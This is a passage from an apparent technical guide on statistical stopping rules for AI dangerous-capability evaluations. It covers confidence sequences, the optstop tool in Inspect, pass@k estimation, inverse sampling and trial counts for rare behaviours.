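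These searches were easier than red teaming because the weaknesses affected whole categories, so a failure on one question helped predict failures on others. In red teaming, a prompt that unlocks a dangerous capability may look nothing like the prompts that didn't unlock it. The frequent passes from weak auditors are more relevant and are a good reason to try the search on a reference model first, as Kaur recommends.

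Hait recommends separating exploration from confirmation when investigators have tuned their methods or targets on the data. An evaluator could use 100 trials to look for the best elicitation method, then run one of the earlier plans on that method with fresh trials. The evaluator discards the first-stage results, including any successes, but the second stage has a constant success rate, and the plan's usual miss probability applies to the chosen method.

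### Choosing which results to score

Adaptive sampling can also reduce the cost of estimating an average score. *CELEUS* (2026) presents a method for a fixed pool of questions when checking each answer is expensive. A smaller model predicts how well the target model did on every question. The evaluator then checks some of the answers, favoring those expected to be most informative, and uses them to correct the predictions. To keep the estimate unbiased, the method divides each correction by the probability of choosing that question, so an error found on a question with a 1 in 50 chance of selection counts 50 times. Every unchecked question must also keep a minimum chance of selection, set in the experiments at 40% of its chance under random sampling.

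The next table gives the median number of answers checked before a 95% confidence sequence narrowed to five percentage points. Both methods use e-processes.

| Benchmark | Questions in pool | Random sampling | CELEUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,156 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 115,700 | 8,144 | 3,242 |
| AG News (news topics) | 127,600 | 15,336 | 5,840 |

The savings are 54%, 60% and 62%. In a separate simulation, *CELEUS* compared the new method with Cer-Eval, an earlier method that uses the same results to regroup the questions during the evaluation and to calculate its interval. When the evaluation stopped, Cer-Eval's 95% interval missed the true value 16.1% of the time, and the new method's interval missed it 2.1% of the time.

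The method saves only on checking answers, because the target model has already answered every question in the pool. This would help an evaluator who pays experts to read long transcripts, but not one whose main expense is running the model. The method also needs a large pool if the result is to apply to similar questions outside it, because the evaluator must then widen the interval by an amount that depends only on the pool's size. That amount is about 0.6 percentage points on either side for 68,221 questions but about 10 for 200 tasks, which is too much to distinguish a 1% success rate from 5%.

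### One average or a guarantee for every task family

An evaluator with several families of tasks can test the average success rate (a pooled design) or keep a separate confidence sequence for each family (a stratified design). Hait compared the two designs using stored results from two language models on 57 academic subjects, to determine which model was better on a weighted average of the subjects.

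The pooled design drew subjects at random according to their weights and used one confidence sequence. It needed a median of 305 questions, each answered by both models, under all three weightings that Hait tried. The best stratified design needed between 23,985 and 30,385, because it had to divide the 5% error limit among 57 subjects and then add up their uncertainties. In theory, a stratified design with J equally weighted groups needs at least about J times as many observations as a pooled one.

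Hait cautions that the stratified design was deliberately conservative, and that sharper methods can combine evidence across groups if only the average matters. The two models in the replay were also chosen after seeing the full results. The size of the gap is therefore specific to this comparison, but evaluators should still decide which guarantee they need before choosing how to sample.

A pooled design can change its task mix during the evaluation if the evaluator records the probability of choosing each task family. Each result gets a weight equal to the family's share of the average divided by that probability. If a family makes up half of the average but the evaluator samples it 10% of the time, its results count five times. Large weights make the estimate noisier, so moving away from the target mix doesn't always help. In Hait's 57-subject comparison, a mix designed to reduce variance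 raised the median number of questions from 305 to 405. In a simulation with four groups, this kind of mix lowered the median from 965 to 765.

An average success rate can hide a dangerous capability that appears in only one type of task. A model that succeeds 20% of the time in one of ten equally common task families, and never in the others, has an average success rate of only 2%, so a pooled test with a 5% threshold would usually clear it. To claim that no family reaches 5%, the evaluator has to test each one. With Wald's simpler boundaries, this takes at least 1,120 trials instead of 112. At $168 a trial, it costs about $188,000 instead of $19,000.

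Those 1,120 trials allow a 1% chance of a miss in each family. That is enough for a single overall verdict, because the evaluator clears the model only if every family passes, and a family at the danger threshold has at most a 1% chance of passing. Hait uses the same argument to show that one model beats another under every weighting in a set. If the evaluator publishes a separate verdict for each family and wants at most a 1% chance of any miss, the correction for multiple tests applies again. Dividing that 1% equally allows each family a 0.1% chance of a miss, which raises the minimum to 168 clean trials per family, or 1,680 in all.

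## Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

The rules so far, which Pilditch calls "inference-based", end sampling once the results support a verdict. Sometimes an evaluator wants to know the success rate itself, perhaps to see how much a new model has improved on the last one. The evaluator can then use what Pilditch calls a "precision-based" rule and stop once the estimate is precise enough.

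A clear verdict can come with a poor estimate. In the running example, a model that succeeds in both of its first two trials gets a verdict of "present", although a 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 16% to 100%. A good estimate can also leave the main question open. Seven successes in 240 trials give a 97% interval from about 1.3% to 6.2%, which doesn't settle whether the rate is above or below the 5% danger threshold. (The 240-trial plan would still declare the capability present, because that verdict only requires evidence against a rate of 1%.)

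### How optstop works

Pilditch's tool optstop stops sampling when the Bayesian credible interval for the success rate is narrower than a width chosen by the evaluator. Given the results and a prior distribution, the success rate lies inside this interval with a stated probability, 97% by default. If the interval is 5 percentage points wide, it extends about 2.5 points on either side of the estimate.

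The tool applies this rule at two levels. Evaluators usually run each task several times, and optstop can stop repeating a task once the estimate of its success rate is precise enough. It also tracks groups of tasks, such as one model's results on one benchmark, and skips the rest of a group once the estimate of the group's average is precise enough. The evaluator sets a width for each level and decides how to divide the tasks into groups.

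For pass-or-fail results, the group estimate comes from a hierarchical model. The model assumes that each task has its own success rate, p, and that the log-odds of these rates, ln(p / (1 − p)), follow a normal distribution, whose mean and spread it estimates from the data. The fewer runs a task has, the further its estimate moves from its own results toward the group average. This partial pooling lets optstop combine tasks with different numbers of runs.

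A second rule, stabilisation, ends sampling when the interval has almost stopped narrowing. The tool fits a straight line to the most recent widths (15 by default) and stops if the slope is close to zero and not getting steeper. Many more trials could still narrow the interval considerably, so AISI overstates when it describes this as the point where more data would add no information. The width shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. An interval 5 points wide after 2,000 trials is narrowing by only about a thousandth of a point per trial, but 6,000 more trials would halve it. If the interval still contains the danger threshold when this rule ends sampling, the verdict is "inconclusive".

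### Running a stopping rule in Inspect

optstop works within Inspect, AISI's open-source framework for running evaluations. A programmer can give Inspect any stopping rule by writing four functions, which its documentation describes on a page called *Early Stopping* (no relation to the course chapter of that name). Inspect calls start_task at the beginning, to register the tasks, and schedule_sample before each run, which can return an instruction to skip it. It calls complete_sample with the scores when a run ends, and complete_task at the end, to add notes to the log. The log also lists every run that the rule skipped, so that others can audit it.

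An evaluator could run Wald's test through the same interface. The complete_sample function would update the score, and schedule_sample would skip all remaining runs once the score reached a boundary. Because successful runs often finish first, complete_sample should add results to the score in the order the runs started.

When a rule of this kind stops an evaluation, runs already under way will still finish. In one of Pilditch's tests, optstop met its criterion at trial 247 in a simulated stop, but a live evaluation ended at trial 259. The tasks must be run in random order, and Inspect does not shuffle them by default. If a benchmark starts with its easiest tasks, an evaluation that stops early will overestimate the model's performance.

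The Inspect documentation suggests skipping further repetitions of a question that a model has repeatedly answered incorrectly. This is risky when rare successes matter, because a model with a 5% success rate on a task will fail five times in a row 77% of the time.

### Why a run of failures looks precise

Success rates near zero produce little variation, so intervals there are narrow. The textbook interval has zero width when every run has failed. *SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026), which proposes a width rule for testing AI programming tools, uses the Wilson interval instead because it behaves better near 0% and 100%. The rule also sets a minimum number of runs and a token budget. But with the paper's example width of 10 points and 95% confidence, testing can stop after 35 straight failures if the minimum is 35 runs or fewer. A model with a 5% success rate has a 17% chance of failing 35 times in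 a row.

Bayesian intervals have the same difficulty. Suppose every trial uses the same task and the prior treats all success rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After n failures in a row, the narrowest 97% credible interval runs from zero to

1 − 0.03^(1/(n + 1))

This falls below 5 points after 68 failures. A model at the danger threshold has a 3.1% chance of failing that many times in a row, so an evaluator who declared the capability absent then would exceed the 1% limit on misses.

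optstop's safeguard makes stopping harder when successes are rare. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, the tool multiplies the width of the interval by 5 before comparing it with the target. A 5-point target then requires an interval less than 1 point wide. The tool also divides the slope allowed by the stabilisation rule by 5. Pilditch links the safeguard to pass@k (the probability of at least one success in k attempts), where a single success can change the conclusion.

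Pilditch tested the safeguard on artificial data with a nominal success rate of 1%. The model's actual rate over all 2,000 simulated trials was 0.65%.

| Multiplier | Trials before stopping | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no safeguard) | 120 | 2.7% |
| 5 (default) | 910 | 0.8% |

Multipliers of 10 and 50 used between 1,590 and 1,920 trials and improved the estimate only slightly.

The early stop produced an estimate that was too high, which makes a false alarm more likely than a miss. The test also applied the safeguard to estimated rates below 10%, while the default threshold is 1%. If optstop uses the same estimate to decide whether the safeguard applies, 2.7% would have been too high to activate it under the default, and sampling would still have stopped at trial 120. An evaluator should check this in a simulation before relying on the default.

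The default setting also gives no extra protection to a model whose estimated rate is 3%, even though its true rate could easily be 5%. Raising the cut-off to 10%, as in the test, would cover such a model but require far more trials. Narrowing the interval to 1 percentage point takes about 9,000 trials for repeated runs of one task with a 5% success rate.

### What the validation covered

The main validation had nine settings, covering low, medium and high performance on each of three types of score. Every setting had about 200 tasks with ten runs each, a target width of 5 points and 97% intervals. Pilditch used shadow mode, in which optstop runs every planned trial and records where it would have stopped. This allows a comparison between the full and shortened versions of the same evaluation.

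| Type of score | Trials saved | Average saving | Average change in score (0 to 1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 59–84% | 73% | 0.006 |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 57–92% | 75% | 0.001 |
| Continuous | 93–97% | 95% | 0.011 |

Across all nine settings, the average change was 0.006 and the largest was 0.022. In a pooled analysis, the estimated average effect of stopping early was 0.0003, with a 97% interval from −0.002 to 0.003. These results are good evidence that optstop preserves average scores on ordinary benchmarks.

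Pilditch's study is weaker evidence about rare dangerous capabilities. None of the nine settings tested the safeguard, because even the lowest success rate, GPT-3.5 Turbo's on difficult mathematics problems, was about 5%. That evaluation would have stopped after 318 trials. The analysis could not rule out that the full run's average score was 2.5 points higher than the shortened run's. That difference hardly matters for a model that scores 50%, but it is more than half the gap between the thresholds in the running example. Under its default settings, the stabilisation rule would not have ended any of the nine evaluations, and Pilditch tested it separately with a slope limit 100 times looser.

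AISI suggests first applying optstop to completed evaluations, then running it in shadow mode, and finally letting it stop live evaluations. This is sensible for benchmark scores, but matching scores in shadow mode offer little reassurance when successes are very rare. If the full run contains no successes, the shortened run will have the same score no matter how early the rule would have stopped it.

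### When intervals miss the true rate

Pilditch simulated 675 evaluations, each with 20, 50 or 100 tasks and ten runs per task, and calculated 94% credible intervals. The intervals contained the true average rate only about 80% of the time when that rate was between 10% and 90%, and 78% of the time when it was 5% or 95%. These evaluations had fixed sizes, so early stopping did not cause the shortfall.

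Pilditch attributes the interval's low coverage partly to small samples and partly to what the interval measures. The second explanation accounts for nearly all of it. The interval describes the average rate on the tasks tested, but the simulation compared it with the average for the whole population of tasks. The choice of tasks contributed as much variance as the individual runs, and the interval allowed only for variance from the runs. A normal approximation then predicts coverage of about 82% and an average width of 7 points, which matches the width Pilditch reports.

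More runs of the same tasks would narrow the interval but provide no information about untested tasks. An evaluator making a claim about a wider class of tasks therefore needs to test more tasks from that class. Otherwise, with the same mix of variance, the upper end of optstop's default 97% interval would fall below the true rate about 6% of the time instead of the expected 1.5%.

Coverage was zero when the true rate was exactly 0%. For numerical stability, the model sets a minimum success rate of 0.25% for every task, so its intervals can never include zero. This is harmless in the running example, since 0.25% is well below both thresholds. But if the danger threshold were 0.1%, optstop could never estimate a rate below the threshold, however many failures it recorded.

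Stopping as soon as an interval is narrow can reduce coverage too. *Precision-based designs for sequential randomized experiments* (2024) shows that the problem disappears as samples become very large, but this is little help with a few dozen trials and almost no successes. *A New Framework of Multistage Estimation* (2008) criticises an earlier method for assuming that a fixed-sample interval keeps its stated coverage when sampling stops this way.

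Statisticians have designed width rules that do guarantee coverage when repeated runs share one success rate. Yaacoub, Moustakides and Mei (2017), in *Optimal Stopping for Interval Estimation in Bernoulli Trials*, describe a correction by Frey. For a 95% interval of plus or minus 5 points, Frey's rule adds six imaginary successes and six imaginary failures when judging the width, and uses a confidence level slightly above 95%. If every trial fails, sampling cannot stop until trial 91. Yaacoub and colleagues also derive a rule that minimises the average number of trials under a chosen prior. In their example, it always stops between trials 59 and 561.

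### The dispute over ignoring the stopping rule

Pilditch justifies repeated checking with the stopping rule principle, which holds that the evidence in a set of results does not depend on the rule that ended sampling. Suppose each trial succeeds with probability p, and the only success in 130 trials comes on the last one. If the evaluator planned 130 trials from the start, the probability of exactly one success is 130 × p × (1 − p)^129. If the evaluator planned to stop at the first success, the probability that it comes on trial 130 is p × (1 − p)^129. The factor of 130 is the same for every value of p, so it cancels in Bayes' theorem and both plans lead to the same conclusion about p.

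The p-value does depend on the plan. When testing against a success rate of 5%, it is 1.0% for the fixed plan and 0.13% for the plan to stop at the first success. Lindsey (1997) quotes the Bayesian objection that conclusions should not depend on "the intentions of the experimenter".

Frequentists reply that the stopping rule affects how often an investigator is wrong. *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (2025) makes this case for significance tests, where repeated checks raise the error rate. Repeatedly checking a posterior probability also raises it. Suppose the evaluator in the running example starts with a uniform prior, checks after every trial, and declares the capability absent once the posterior probability that the success rate is 5% or more falls below 1%. The evaluator can first do this after 89 straight failures. For a model with a success rate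 of exactly 5%, the probability of a miss is 1.0% at that point and reaches about 2.5% by trial 197.

The posterior probability is still calibrated if success rates follow the uniform prior. In that case, at most 1% of the models that this rule cleared would have a rate of 5% or more, since most models above the threshold would be far above it and would almost never pass. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) proves in general that posterior odds keep this kind of calibration under any stopping rule. But the proof averages over the prior, and a limit on misses has to hold for a model at the danger threshold.

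The Bayesian argument is therefore only as good as the prior, as de Heide and Grünwald (2017) emphasise in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*. In their simulations with a default prior, posterior odds at particular parameter values were roughly right when the sample size was fixed, but not when the investigator could stop early. They also asked several Bayesians who use a standard prior for success rates whether they would accept a bet that was favourable under that prior. Most refused, which suggests that they used the prior for convenience and did not believe it.

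optstop's default prior is a poor description of beliefs about rare capabilities. It centres a typical task's success rate on 50%, with only about a 2.5% probability that the rate is below 5% and a 0.1% probability that it is below 1%. Evaluators can change these settings. Pilditch also acknowledges that the principle does not strictly apply to optstop's rule for individual tasks, because the prior there depends on the results. The justification for that rule is that the prior's influence fades as runs accumulate.

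The two sides agree about Wald's test, which has both a Bayesian interpretation and guaranteed error limits. De Heide and Grünwald point out that this guarantee usually fails for Bayesian tests whose null hypothesis covers a range of values. An evaluator who uses such a test and has promised a 1% limit on misses should calculate how often the whole procedure clears a model at the danger threshold.

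### When to add a threshold rule

A width rule can stop too early or far too late for a danger verdict, because it doesn't depend on where the danger threshold is. The table compares a width rule (5-point target, 97% interval, uniform prior) with the simpler version of Wald's test, for repeated runs of one task.

| How often the model succeeds | Width rule, no safeguard | Wald's test |
|---|---|---|
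| Never | 68 trials | 112 trials |
| Half the time | about 1,880 | 4 on average |
| Always | 68 | 2 |

With the safeguard, a model that never succeeds would need 348 trials, more than the running example's budget of 300. At $168 a trial, testing a model that succeeds half the time would cost about $316,000 under the width rule and less than $700 under Wald's test.

optstop is a good choice for benchmarks with many tasks and success rates well away from zero, when the aim is to compare models or follow a trend. For a danger verdict, the evaluator should add a threshold rule and let it decide. If optstop ends sampling before Wald's score reaches a boundary, the verdict is "inconclusive". With the simpler boundaries, stopping this way keeps both errors within their limits. If the score reaches a boundary first, the evaluator can report the verdict and continue only if a better estimate is worth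 the cost. Should a model cleared as "absent" then start to succeed, the evaluator can withdraw the verdict, which can only reduce the probability of a miss.

An evaluator who wants one interval to serve both purposes should make it narrower than the gap between the acceptable rate and the danger threshold. In the running example, the interval should be narrower than 4 points so that it cannot contain both 1% and 5%. Reaching that width takes roughly 340 trials for a model with a success rate of 3%. The evaluator should also simulate the complete procedure at success rates of 1% and 5%, because the interval's stated probability does not reliably indicate how often the procedure will produce false alarms or misses.

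## Stopping when the claim is about many attempts (pass@k)

The thresholds so far have applied to a single run, but an attacker who fails can often try again. The evaluator may then care more about pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k independent attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Retrying matters most when successes are rare. In the running example, a model at the acceptable rate of 1% has a pass@10 of 9.6% and a pass@100 of 63%. A model at the 5% danger threshold has a pass@10 of 40% and a pass@100 of 99.4%.

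### When retrying helps an attacker

pass@k describes an attacker who can afford k attempts, loses nothing by failing, and recognises a success. Someone breaking into a poorly monitored network comes close, because they can tell when they are in. Someone with a hundred candidate designs for a pathogen does not, because finding out which one works takes laboratory time for each.

A failed attempt may also alert the defenders. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and each failure has a 10% chance of locking the attacker out permanently. The attacker then succeeds only about 34% of the time, even with no other limit on attempts.

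An attacker who cannot recognise success reliably faces a similar ceiling. If 1% of a model's outputs work and another 4% only appear to, the first output that looks right will work 20% of the time, no matter how many the attacker generates. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this effect on programming problems by letting models retry until a solution passed a basic set of tests, then checking it against a more thorough set. When a wrong solution carried a realistic penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. Solutions that passed the basic tests were also more likely to be wrong if they came from weaker models. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) adds that using more AI judges can make a wrong answer more likely to be accepted if the judges share blind spots.

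Scoring has to be more accurate when k is large. If the scoring software wrongly records a success in one trial out of 1,000, a model that can never do the task will appear to have a pass@1,000 of 63%.

Brooker (2026), in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, calls pass@k "exponentially forgiving" and argues that it makes AI products look better than they are, since few users are happy with one success in ten tries. Brooker makes an exception for simple tasks with reliable evaluators and no human in the loop. Some automated attacks fit that description, so pass@k can still be a good measure of danger.

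The choice of k can also change how two models compare. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) compared a model before and after fine-tuning on about 500 business tasks. Fine-tuning raised the average success rate by 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the type of business. But the difference in pass@5 was not statistically significant, and pass@20 was almost the same. Fine-tuning mainly made the model more consistent at tasks it could already do, which matters less to an attacker with twenty attempts.

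### Estimating pass@k from trials

Suppose the evaluator runs one task n times and c of the trials succeed. The standard estimate of pass@k, from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If c of n trials succeed, C(n − c, k) of the C(n, k) possible groups of k trials contain only failures. The pass@k estimate is the share of groups that include at least one success. With one success in 100 trials, a tenth of the groups of ten include it, so the estimate of pass@10 is 10%. If the trials are independent and the evaluator fixed n in advance, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many evaluations equals the true value.

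The formula needs at least k trials per task, because with fewer there are no groups of k to count. Substituting the observed success rate c/n for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k works for any n, but it underestimates pass@k on average. For a model with a 5% success rate and ten trials, this estimate averages 28%, while the true pass@10 is 40%.

Running exactly k trials is allowed but gives a crude estimate, which is 100% if any trial succeeded and 0% otherwise. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) says that the number of trials, n, should be reasonably large relative to k. Chen and colleagues used 200 trials for values of k up to 100. *Beyond Pass@k* also criticises software testers who treat the test cases for one program as separate attempts. An evaluator would make the same mistake by counting the stages of one network attack as separate trials.

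### Converting the threshold

An evaluator who wants to limit pass@k can turn the limit into a success rate for a single trial. If the capability counts as present when pass@k is at least q, the danger threshold is

p_D = 1 − (1 − q)^(1/k)

The acceptable rate converts the same way. For repeated runs of one task, pass@k rises whenever p does, so every stopping rule in the earlier sections works with the converted thresholds.

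The running example's thresholds of 1% and 5% are reasonable for an attacker with about ten attempts, who would succeed at least once 9.6% of the time at the lower threshold and 40% of the time at the upper one. An attacker with 100 attempts would succeed 63% of the time even at the 1% threshold, which the example treats as acceptable. To bring that attacker's chances down to 9.6% and 40%, the evaluator must lower the thresholds to about 0.10% and 0.51%. The simpler version of Wald's test then needs at least 1,117 clean trials for a verdict of "absent" instead of 112.

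### What a clean sheet rules out

If all n attempts fail, the standard estimate of pass@k and its usual standard error are both zero for every k up to n. The evaluator needs an upper limit on pass@k instead.

A model with success rate p produces n failures in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If this is below α, the evaluator can rule out that p with confidence 1 − α. The highest rate that remains possible satisfies (1 − p)^n = α. Raising both sides to the power k/n gives (1 − p)^k = α^(k/n), and therefore

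pass@k ≤ 1 − α^(k/n)

After n trials with no successes, the upper bound on pass@k depends only on the ratio of k to n. With 100 such trials, the bound at 95% confidence is 26% for pass@10 and 95% for pass@100. An evaluator who sees no successes in exactly k trials can therefore report an estimate of 0% but cannot rule out a pass@k of 90%.

The table gives the number of clean trials needed to rule out a pass@k of 50% or more. The last column matches the running example's 1% limit on misses.

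| Attempts available to the attacker (k) | Success rate per trial at which pass@k is 50% | Clean trials, 95% confidence | Clean trials, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 10 | 6.7% | 44 | 67 |
| 100 | 0.69% | 433 | 665 |
| 1,000 | 0.069% | 4,322 | 6,644 |

These figures assume that the evaluator chose n in advance. The evaluator can still watch the results as they arrive, as long as a verdict of "absent" requires all n trials to finish without a success. An evaluator who might stop at any time can instead take the upper limit on the per-attempt success rate from a confidence sequence and convert it to a limit on pass@k. The sequence described earlier gives a limit of 5% after 126 trials without a success, which converts to 40% for pass@10.

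### Why stopping at the first success inflates the rate

An evaluator who only wants to know whether a model can ever do a task will naturally stop at the first success. This can save a lot of money. If the success rate is 5% and the plan allows up to 100 trials, the evaluation takes about 20 trials on average. Stopping early also doesn't change one estimate of pass@k, the proportion of tasks solved within k attempts, because further attempts after a success can't change whether the task counts as solved.

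The trouble starts when the evaluator turns the result into a success rate. If the first success comes at trial N, the obvious estimate is 1/N. Its average is

p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p)

which is about 16% when the true rate is 5%. Lucky early successes are responsible for most of the error. The model succeeds on the first trial 5% of the time, and the estimate is then 100%, which alone contributes 5 points to the average. Successes on the second and third trials contribute almost 4 more. For a harmless model with a 1% success rate, the average estimate is 4.7%, close to the danger threshold.

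The remedy is inverse sampling, which Mendo (2010), in *Asymptotically Optimum Estimation of a Probability in Inverse Binomial Sampling*, traces to a 1945 paper by J. B. S. Haldane. The evaluator chooses a number r of at least 2, continues until the r-th success, and estimates the success rate as

(r − 1) / (N − 1)

where N is the total number of trials. To see why this is unbiased, consider the first trial, which succeeds with probability p. The last trial is always a success, and the other r − 1 successes are equally likely to fall anywhere in the first N − 1 trials. Given N, the chance that the first trial was a success is therefore (r − 1)/(N − 1), and the average of that chance over all possible values of N has to be p.

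According to *Estimation of a probability in inverse binomial sampling* (2010), no other unbiased estimator has a smaller variance. Using r/N instead would still overestimate the rate. This bias may be considerable when r is small, according to *Inverse Sampling for Nonasymptotic Sequential Estimation of Bounded Variable Means* (2007). With r = 2 and a true rate of 5%, r/N averages 8.9%.

The same correction works for pass@k. The evaluator leaves out the final success and enters N − 1 trials and r − 1 successes in the standard formula. If the fifth success comes at trial 81, the estimated success rate is 4/80, or 5%, and the estimated pass@10 is 42%. Counting all five successes in 81 trials would give 6.2% and 49%.

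Mendo (2026) notes in *Efficient estimation of relative risk, odds ratio and their logarithms* that inverse sampling, which continues until r successes, takes r/p trials on average at success rate p. Waiting for five successes takes about 100 trials at a 5% success rate and 500 at 1%, and it never ends if the model cannot do the task, so the evaluator needs to set a maximum. The earlier 240-trial plan already stopped at the fifth success and concluded "present". Without that plan's early looks for "absent", the estimate is unbiased if the evaluator reports 4/(N − 1) when the fifth success comes on trial N, and c/240 when all 240 trials end with c successes, fewer than five. The early looks would require a separate correction.

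An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. *Probability Estimation with Truncated Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2019) gives a rule that keeps the estimate within a chosen percentage of the true rate. To be within 50% of the true rate with 95% confidence, the rule requires 52 successes, which takes about 1,040 trials at a 5% success rate. This is far more than a verdict needs. An evaluator who uses Wald's test can ignore the correction when choosing a verdict, because Wald's boundaries already allow for stopping early. The evaluator should still apply the correction to any success rate in the report.

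### How an average hides one solvable task

Most evaluations use several tasks, and the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k does not apply to the average success rate across them. Chen and colleagues give three programming problems that their model solved 90%, 17% and 0.5% of the time. The pass@10 values for these problems are almost 100%, 84% and 5%, with an average of 63%. Applying the formula to the average success rate of 36% would give 99%. Milletarì and Kundu therefore recommend calculating pass@k for each task and then averaging.

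Calculating pass@k from the average success rate can only overstate the average pass@k, so it is cautious for a claim about the average. An attacker, however, may need only one task to be solvable. Suppose a model fails five times on each of 20 tasks. The 100 failures limit the average success rate to about 3% at 95% confidence, and the average pass@10 to 26%. Each task has only five failures, which limit its success rate to 45% and its pass@10 to 99.7%. The model may have a 45% success rate against one kind of system, which would make success within ten attempts almost certain, and still have a 5% chance of failing all five trials.

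The average is still the right measure if the tasks are interchangeable examples of one skill and the attacker cannot choose among them. If each task represents a different target or route to harm, the evaluator has to test each one separately, as with the task families described earlier.

Differences between tasks also affect elicitation. A language model's temperature setting controls how random its output is. In tests of one small model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 was best for pass@100. On any single task, the temperature with the highest success rate is best for every k, so the change must come from the mix of tasks, with higher temperatures reducing success on easy problems and increasing it on hard ones. An evaluator who tunes the temperature for single attempts may therefore underestimate what an attacker could do with 100 attempts.

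### Predicting pass@k beyond the number of trials

A large developer's model may face millions of attempts, far more than any evaluator can run. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) predict pass@k from a much smaller sample. They assume that success rates vary across tasks according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The number of successes on each task then follows a beta-binomial distribution. They find the values of a and b that make the observed counts most likely, then average 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted curve, where p is a task's success rate.

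They also give each new trial to the task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the task with the fewest attempts. When k is large, pass@k depends almost entirely on the hardest tasks, because an attacker with 100 attempts is almost certain to solve an easy task whether its success rate per attempt is 25% or 75%.

Kazdan and colleagues tested the method on programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests, using records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems per dataset. They calculated the true pass@k from all the attempts and predicted it from a small fraction of them, which in one comparison was 10,000 attempts for a whole dataset, or roughly 50 to 100 per problem. The new method's predictions were closest to the true values across models and datasets, for k up to 1,000. The common alternative, which fits a straight line to the logarithms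 of k and pass@k, sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. An earlier method based on beta distributions consistently underestimated pass@k when k was large.

It is less certain how much the sampling strategy contributes on its own. Kazdan and colleagues found its effect difficult to isolate on the real data. On artificial data, the strategy helped most when there were a few very hard tasks among many easy ones.

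The method assumes that attempts at a task are independent and have the same success rate, which is always above zero. Kazdan and colleagues say that this excludes attackers who adapt their prompts to earlier refusals and models that repair their code after seeing an error. They could not check predictions about success rates below about 1 in 10,000 because they had only 10,000 attempts per problem.

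### What a prediction can support

Pass@k is difficult to predict from an average success rate. Suppose a model attempts an enormous number of tasks once each and succeeds on 5% of them. If it has a 5% chance on every task, its pass@100 is 99.4%. If it always succeeds on 5% of the tasks and never on the rest, its pass@100 is 5%. Adding more tasks with one trial each will never distinguish these two cases.

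*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves a general version of this. With n trials on each of a random set of tasks, the results determine the average pass@k for k up to n. For larger k, they usually narrow it only to a range, even with unlimited tasks. Adding tasks makes the estimates more precise, but extending them to larger k requires more trials per task.

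To see how wide the range is in practice, Singh and Singh used records of 10,000 attempts per problem and calculated what an evaluator could learn from an unlimited number of similar problems.

| Model and problems | Actual pass@1,000 | Possible range with 16 trials per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, mathematics | 93% | 83% to 99.9% |
| Llama-3-70B, programming | 29% | 22% to 50% |

With 64 trials per problem, both ranges shrank to 0.2 percentage points or less. But this calculation leaves out the uncertainty from having a limited number of problems. Singh and Singh also give an exact limit that includes this uncertainty. With 16 trials on each of 100 to 150 problems, that limit could not rule out a pass@1,000 of almost 100% in any of their four datasets.

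They then checked the beta-binomial method on the same records. For the programming problems, it predicted a pass@1,000 of 28%, when the best estimate under the same assumptions was 32%. Its predictions were also slightly too low on two sets of mathematics problems. On a set of easier mathematics problems, it overestimated success, predicting a failure rate of 0.001% after 1,000 attempts when the actual rate was about 0.2%. These errors are small in percentage points, but underestimates are a problem for anyone who wants to declare a capability absent.

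The method is least useful when every trial has failed, which is the result that most often leads to a verdict of "absent". The curve that best fits the data then puts every task's success rate at zero, so the predicted pass@k is 0% for any k, whether there were ten trials or ten thousand. An absence claim therefore has to rest on the clean-sheet limit or, if there were some successes, on an upper limit from one of the earlier methods.

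Predictions are more helpful when a model has already succeeded at some tasks. A high predicted pass@1,000 is a good reason to run more trials on the hardest tasks, or to start work on safeguards before the evaluation ends. Singh and Singh recommend reporting direct estimates, the range compatible with the data, and model-based predictions separately, so that readers can see which figures depend on an assumed curve.

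None of these limits covers an attacker who learns from failure. If each attempt builds on the last, the success rate may rise as the attack goes on, and a hundred separate failures reveal little about the hundredth linked attempt. The evaluator can test this directly by treating the whole campaign as one trial, in which the model keeps its notes and tries up to k times. Keeping misses to 1% at a 5% danger threshold would then take at least 90 clean campaigns. With ten attempts in each, that is 900 attempts, at a cost of about $151,000 if each costs $168. (A later section compares a few long attempts with many short ones.)

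## Stopping when the behaviour is rare

Some behaviours would be dangerous even if they appeared in only one run in 10,000, because millions of people use the model or because a single instance could do great harm. The danger threshold must then be far below 5%, and declaring the behaviour absent soon requires more trials than any budget allows.

### The rule of three

A clean sheet of n trials has probability (1 − p)^n, so keeping the miss probability to at most α requires

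n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n is about −ln(α)/p. For α = 5%, −ln(α) is almost exactly 3, so after n clean trials the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Kaur credits to a 1983 medical paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand. For α = 1%, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Danger threshold | Clean trials, 5% miss probability | Clean trials, 1% miss probability | Cost of the 5% column at $168 a trial |
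|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 | about $50,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | about $500,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | about $5 million |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,515 | about $50 million |

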